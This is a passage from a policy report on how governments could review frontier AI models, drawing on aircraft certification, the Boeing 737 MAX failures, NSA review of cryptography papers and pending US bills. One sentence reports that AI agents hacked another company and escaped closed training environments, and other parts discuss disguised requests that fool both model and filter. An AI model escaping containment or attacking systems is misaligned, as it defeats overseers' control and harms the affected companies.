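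Finally, the FDA can require a warning or another study, restrict distribution, or remove the drug, depending on the problem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that American officials lack proportionate remedies for AI and rely on emergency export controls and private pressure. With more options in June 2026, they could have ordered Anthropic to block the suspect type of request in Fable 5 while it improved the filters, and let customers keep using the model for everything else.

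## How does it compare with aircraft certification?

US airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design against published safety standards. AI testing has no such standards, but both systems are weaker because the manufacturer understands the product far better than the officials who check it. The FAA handed most of the review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before certifying the aircraft in 2017, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

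### How a new aircraft gets its certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first applies and briefs the agency on the aircraft. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet, and writes special conditions for novel features that the ordinary rules don't cover. Next, the manufacturer drafts plans for proving compliance with each rule through tests, analysis, inspections or simulations. Both sides therefore know what counts as proof before the main tests begin.

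The FAA then audits the factory, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. If the design meets every requirement, the agency issues a type certificate. According to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook chapter, this certificate approves the design, but an aircraft needs a separate airworthiness certificate before it can fly. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate to show that it can build the same aircraft consistently.

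After approving an aircraft, the FAA can still order airlines to inspect a part or change a procedure, or ground a whole fleet.

Aircraft certification takes years. An application to certify an airliner stays valid for five years, according to the federal rules on CustomsMobile, and Boeing needed almost that long to get the MAX certified. By comparison, ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

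### Delegation to the manufacturer

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every design in full, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. It has done this for more than 50 years. The current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the inspector general's figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

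The scheme assumes that the FAA will delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the novel and dangerous ones. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form. After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from nine foreign authorities, NASA and the FAA itself, to review its work. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself reduce safety, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

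### How the 737 MAX passed

The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA mainly examines the parts a manufacturer has changed and whatever those changes affect. The rule also allows exceptions, and Boeing persuaded the agency, partly on grounds of cost, that the MAX didn't need a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts.

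Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its handling in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had put a gentler version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

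The table draws on the House report and on The Columbian's account of a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing never passed on the result |
| June 2013 | Staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might bring more certification work and pilot training | The FAA got a brief description with few details |
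| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS act at low speeds and raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement | FAA test pilots learned of the change, but the engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not |
| The same day | Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who agreed thought that MCAS still had its original limits |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submitted two safety assessments that covered MCAS | The FAA had kept both for itself, but now let Boeing approve them |

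In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by the time it certified the aircraft in March 2017, all 91.

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA on "numerous occasions" of MCAS's wider range, and that FAA staff had seen it in test flights. This is partly true, but Boeing did not submit documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The information that did reach the FAA went to separate groups, and nobody there put it together.

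In December 2015, one of Boeing's delegated engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activations. Colleagues decided that pilots could handle the problem with familiar procedures and that MCAS didn't need a redesign. The engineer didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required it. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the delegated staff who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

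On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that plane's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew which switches to use. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

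The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, between the crashes. It had already estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames regulatory capture, along with Boeing's secrecy and engineering mistakes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on the FAA's poor awareness of MCAS and its shortage of experienced staff. These explanations are compatible, since an agency without enough engineers has little choice but to trust the manufacturer. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules, so better enforcement of the old rules might not have prevented the crashes.

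### The reforms, and delegation today

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can act without a pilot's command, and report later changes. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA also approves the people who do delegated work, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with them.

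The FAA had let the MAX fly again a month earlier, with repaired software that compares both sensors. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of the repair, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's delegated staff were still not independent enough. The office made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open. One of those two is to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs, an issue central to the MAX case.

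Congress and the FAA changed delegation but kept it. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. That September it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. This was only about 20 months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which led the FAA to limit Boeing's production. Alternating weeks is a sensible precaution because it lets the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's.

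### Which mistakes could AI testers repeat?

The 737 MAX case is better evidence against review by a regulator that doesn't understand the product than against government review in general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits certification with a major part in an excellent safety record, with a worldwide average over five years of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

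AI testers are in a weaker position than the FAA was. The FAA had a legal right to demand Boeing's data, while UK AISI and CAISI depend on what developers agree to share. Even a legal right to data has limited value if officials don't know what to ask for. The FAA's engineers didn't know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, so they had no reason to ask about it. A useful rule for AI would require developers to report changes such as new tools, weaker filters or a large jump in a dangerous ability, even if no one asks.

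Developers could also use labels as Boeing did. Charnock and colleagues suggest lighter testing for minor updates, which is reasonable if someone other than the developer decides which updates are minor. A model with a small change in its version number may still have a dangerous new ability.

Boeing made MCAS stronger late in development, and the safety documents didn't fully reflect the change. AI testers face the same problem when a developer releases a different checkpoint from the one they tested. They could say in advance which changes would invalidate their findings. For example, replacing a filter with a stricter one might require only a notice, while further training on hacking tasks would require another test.

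Officials also need to share information with each other. FAA test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS, but the engineer who recommended delegating its approval did not. Similarly, in the American review of AI models, if the NSA learns of a late change and CAISI doesn't, CAISI could praise the safeguards on an outdated version of the model.

Commercial deadlines are harder to deal with. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and one told investigators that a programme mantra was "the value of a day". AI companies also race their competitors to launch, and government testers have sometimes had only a few days with a model. The pressure at Boeing also gave staff a reason to call MCAS an addition to an existing function, because a new function might have required expensive training. An AI developer that expects a longer review for a "covered" model would have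 a similar reason to describe the model's abilities modestly.

If a government copies aviation, as Dario Amodei proposes, and lets developers' staff test models on its behalf, it should give those staff a way to contact officials privately from the start. The Boeing engineer who asked the right question three years before the first crash raised it only within the company.

### What aviation can measure and AI can't

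Aviation regulators have decades of records and know many of the ways an aircraft can fail. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, CNN found at least 216 American reports since 2004 of airflow-angle sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. A reviewer who knew that MCAS relied on one such sensor could have expected problems.

Regulators also have numerical targets. For large airliners, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it. Test flights can't prove such a low rate. To be 95% confident of it from flying alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to fly that many hours.

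Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If a system acts only when two independent sensors agree, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the target. With one sensor, the chance is 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times worse than the target.

AI testers can't safely multiply failure rates in this way. Suppose a model wrongly answers one in 100 harmful requests, and a separate filter misses one in 100. If the failures were independent, one request in 10,000 would get through. But the same way of disguising a request may fool both, and then the figure could be close to one in 100. An attacker can also search for that disguise and reuse it.

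Aviation's risk estimates are least reliable where they depend on human behaviour. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false MCAS activation in about four seconds, and its own analysis rated the event as catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds. The four-second assumption helped Boeing justify using a single sensor. Most estimates of harm from AI depend even more on human behaviour, including what criminals will attempt and how quickly defenders will notice.

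Crashes also give aviation regulators evidence that AI testers rarely get. Investigators recover flight recorders, look for a cause and publish what they find, so every airline can learn from one accident. A US requirement to report serious AI incidents, like the EU's, would help testers build a similar record, even before anyone agrees on a safety standard.

### How the MAX strained mutual recognition

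The United States and the European Union have had an aviation safety agreement since 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home market does the main certification work. The other authority then "validates" the design, which means it examines selected items, accepts most of the remaining findings and issues its own certificate. This saves manufacturers from going through the whole process twice.

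It also means that a mistake by one regulator can spread to the other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied heavily on the FAA's work when it validated the MAX. At the June 2013 meeting, Boeing's staff had also agreed to keep their presentation to EASA consistent with the description of MCAS as a mere addition. EASA was therefore unlikely to choose MCAS for close examination.

Trust in the FAA suffered after the second crash. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the international panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. EASA reviewed the repaired aircraft itself and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. It also said it would examine American designs more closely.

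The agreement survived because both sides still had common standards, access to technical evidence and the right to check for themselves. British and American AI testers have little of this. If they ever recheck samples of each other's work, the MAX case suggests they should look at features that the developer calls minor, because the first tester is most likely to have skipped those.

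## Should review be voluntary or required by law?

A law could require developers to submit their models for testing, which they can decline to do under the voluntary American system. It would also have to settle questions that officials now answer in private, such as how dangerous a model must be before the government can hold it back. The current system is partly compulsory, since a Commerce Department official has hinted at export controls for companies that don't take part, but it has no published standard and no appeal process.

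### Four designs

Under voluntary access, the developer decides whether to submit a model and whether to release it. Mandatory testing without a government veto over release removes only the first choice. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes close to this design. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes compulsory tests at the Energy Department, with daily fines for developers who don't comply. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could apparently deploy a model as long as they took part in the programme, whatever the test results.

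Under licensing, a developer needs permission to release a model. This suits a few very capable models better than AI in general. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), describes licensing as mandatory certification before release and calls it impractical for a technology that may end up in almost every product.

Finally, a government can accredit private bodies to do the reviews. The main American example is the bipartisan Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act of July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

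| Design | Who decides on release | Criteria | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access (the June order) | The developer | A classified hacking threshold | Up to 30 days | None under the order |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | The developer, after the test | The testing agency's | Needed, or a slow test works as a veto | Mainly against fines |
| Licensing | The government | Needs a published standard of proof | Needs a rule for missed deadlines | To the agency, then a court |
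| Accredited outside review | The developer, unless the government or a court steps in | Government standards, private methods | Regular reports instead of one review | To a court |
| American AI Security Act (below) | The developer, if it carries out the NSA's recommendations | Commerce Department regulations | 30 days, plus 30 more | Probably to a court |

Requiring tests without letting the government block a release would be the smallest change, and it would still give officials information they can't count on today. But the developer could ignore a bad result. In the earlier example, a test was worth running only if the developer acted on at least 36% of its alarms, and the same holds when the test is required by law.

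### When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

The NSA has tried voluntary review before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, and the agency feared that foreign governments would use them. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted legal power to restrict such papers. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary system instead.

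Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. The agency could ask an author to make changes or not to publish, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If the author and the agency disagreed, an advisory committee would review the dispute, and the NSA would not choose most of its members. The author could publish regardless of the committee's view. But one member of the study group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978, the government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions at the NSA's request.

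Some researchers took part in the NSA's review, and the agency seems to have objected to few papers. But authors who skipped the review faced no penalty, and as cryptography grew into an international field, many researchers had no reason to consult an American spy agency.

Another weakness of voluntary review is that one party's agreement to withhold a paper may not stop others who have copies from releasing it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software, and Xerox agreed. But someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. During the 1990s the main dispute moved to compulsory export licences for encryption software.

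The 1981 system handled disagreements better than Executive Order 14409, which gives developers nobody to appeal to. Voluntary review may also work better for frontier models than it did for papers, because only a few companies can build them and weights are harder to leak than a short manuscript. But a professor usually lost little by waiting a few weeks, while a company that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

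### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced this bill on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had complained in June, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), that a purely voluntary order "lacks real teeth". According to MeriTalk, the bill would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
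2. Before first releasing a model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* adds that it can extend the review once, by another 30 days.
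4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

This covers more dangers than the June order, whose benchmark measures only hacking. It also gives Commerce a role in setting the rules that the NSA applies, although the NSA would help write them.

The bill is close to a licensing law because a developer that rejects a recommendation generally can't release its model. But the government would have to act to block a release, much as the FDA must object within 30 days to stop a company from starting a drug trial.

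The Gottheimer–Lawler bill partly answers an objection from David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council. In August he called a different plan for federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he expected models to wait in line for tests while China caught up. Under the bill, a long queue would more likely lead to releases without a finished review than to delays.

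Suppose five companies each submit six models or substantial updates a year, and the NSA can examine three at a time. If each review takes 30 days, the agency can complete about 36 a year (3 × 365 / 30), enough for all 30. If each takes 60 days, it can complete only about 18, and companies could release the other 12 without a full review. The agency could review the most dangerous models first, but it might also rush some reviews to meet a deadline, as critics suspect the FDA has done.

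The power to make binding recommendations needs limits. If the NSA told a developer to block a particular hacking technique, the developer could do so and show that the block worked. But a recommendation to make jailbreaks impossible, which Anthropic thought officials wanted in June, would amount to a ban. Congress could require each recommendation to name a specific problem the review found and a test that would show when the developer has fixed it.

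A developer could probably challenge a recommendation in court, since federal law generally allows lawsuits against final agency decisions. But a case that takes a year is of little use to a company whose model will be out of date in six months. A right to a court decision within a few weeks would be far more useful.

### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much broader law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

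- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee.
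- A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
- Regulators would hold back models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He did not propose specific thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would leave those to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the renamed CAISI.

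Amodei's main argument for a legal mandate is that a single company that ignores voluntary rules can put the public at risk. Anthropic's own conduct partly supports this. It waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research into more capable ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone. A company may be unwilling to wait longer if its competitors don't. However, Anthropic did postpone training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

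Sacks had anticipated the argument in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He also thought the risk of being sued over a damaging cyberattack already gave them a reason to be careful. Lawsuits work best when the company can pay and the victim knows who caused the harm, but victims of cyberattacks often don't know. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither is enough alone.

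Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" because of its fixed costs. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his objection that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so whether this objection applies depends on how Congress defines those companies.

Among critics who want stricter rules, Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay but said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the company should be judged "on the basis of its actions". This is a good test, and Anthropic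 could pass it by supporting a strong bill when one comes up for a vote.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of research for only half that time, and the previous model could still be used in the meantime. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

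Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise the most serious objection. They argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with "a stamp of approval". A legal mandate could give testers more time and better access, but it can't make their methods reliable. A law could at least require the agency to publish what its tests didn't cover, so that permission to release a model doesn't look like proof of safety.

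The choice of which dangers to review matters too. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from harms that exist today, such as the use of AI in war. A review that covers only hacking, weapons and loss of control would leave those present harms to other laws.

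### Could private evaluators do the work?

A House draft bill from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed reviewer, called an "independent verification organization", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act.

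The verifiers would monitor companies continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the plan. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

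Supporters prefer private verifiers to a bigger CAISI because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Competing firms would have a reason to invent better tests, and could pay salaries that a government office can't match. Requiring officials to persuade a judge also protects developers from arbitrary decisions, though a court may be too slow if the danger is urgent.

The weakness is that verifiers may compete to be lenient. Suppose each verifier catches a serious flaw 80% of the time, and a developer can try three and show the government only the best result. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the chance that a flawed model passes rises from 20% to about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

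As a partial remedy, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 proposes a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would prevent developers from shopping for evaluators. The evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, although the developer would have to hire them. They would be more independent if the government collected a fee from developers and used it to pay them.

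Evaluators can have ties to AI companies besides money. Sacks accuses METR, which has assessed Anthropic's models, of being "intertwined" with the company's investors and staff. Many evaluators will also have friends or former colleagues at the companies they assess. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Evaluators also need enough access. thezvi writes that developers have let evaluators into their offices but have not shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that compulsory tests and audits would be very effective, since a company can follow the wording of a rule without taking it seriously. A law would have to specify what evaluators may see and penalise companies that withhold it.

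### Separating the rule-maker from the judge

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a way to get independent assessors who already have security clearances. It objected that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

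The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres as assessors. These nonprofit centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure facilities and experience with AI or cybersecurity, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

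This would solve the problem of developers paying their own evaluators, but it would do less about political pressure. Several of the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to contradict it. Publishing the assessor's conclusion, without the dangerous details, whenever the agency overrules it would make such pressure easier to notice. An extra assessor also takes time. If the centre needed 20 of the order's 30 days, the NSA would have 10 left to decide.

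The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, so a small water company might qualify because a city depends on it, even if it has never been a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House could adopt all of these proposals without waiting for Congress.

### Hard cases

The case for compulsory review is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. A law that covered American open-weight models would fill a gap in the White House framework, but it couldn't do much about a Chinese company that posts its weights online. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and block agencies from buying software that relies on them. That could protect agencies from hidden flaws, but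 criminals could still download the models.

Foreign competition also limits how long a review can reasonably take. If American developers lead the best open Chinese model by about four months, as NIST estimated, a 60-day review would halve that lead for customers. The delay would matter less for research, since the developer could train its next model during the review.

The effect of required review on small developers depends mostly on the threshold. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would exempt most start-ups, but also a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would set the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets it at 10²⁶.

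If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Many start-ups can raise that much. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, but that cost will fall as chips improve, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets officials change its definition of the models it covers only with the approval of Congress. A better law might use computing power to decide which models must take a short screening test, and require a full review only of those that do well on it.

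The largest gap in any review tied to release is the models that a company uses internally. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, and AP reports that agents have escaped from companies' closed training environments. A review before public release can't prevent an accident that happens months earlier. Amodei's plan covers this period, but it would put officials inside a company's research process, where they would have to judge unfinished models. Requiring early notice, secure storage and prompt reports of accidents would be less intrusive, and the government could use its power to stop training only in cases of specific, serious danger.

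Updates are difficult to regulate because a law has to say how much change triggers a new review. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill applies to "substantial modifications", and the June House draft defines a "material modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer could avoid either rule by making many small changes. If a ten-point rise on a hacking test triggers a review, five updates that each raise the score by four points would add 20 points without triggering one. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they reviewed, instead of the last one released.

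### What the new Congress could pass

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that haven't passed by then. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority.

Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House.

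A legal requirement may be hard to achieve. In September, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful and thinks Republicans who have seen the consequences of inaction may cooperate on AI safety.

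Wiblin suggests starting with measures that might win a veto-proof majority, such as mandatory reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as one that funds the government. Rules passed this way would probably be narrower than Amodei's plan, but they could still include a mandatory test with a fixed deadline.
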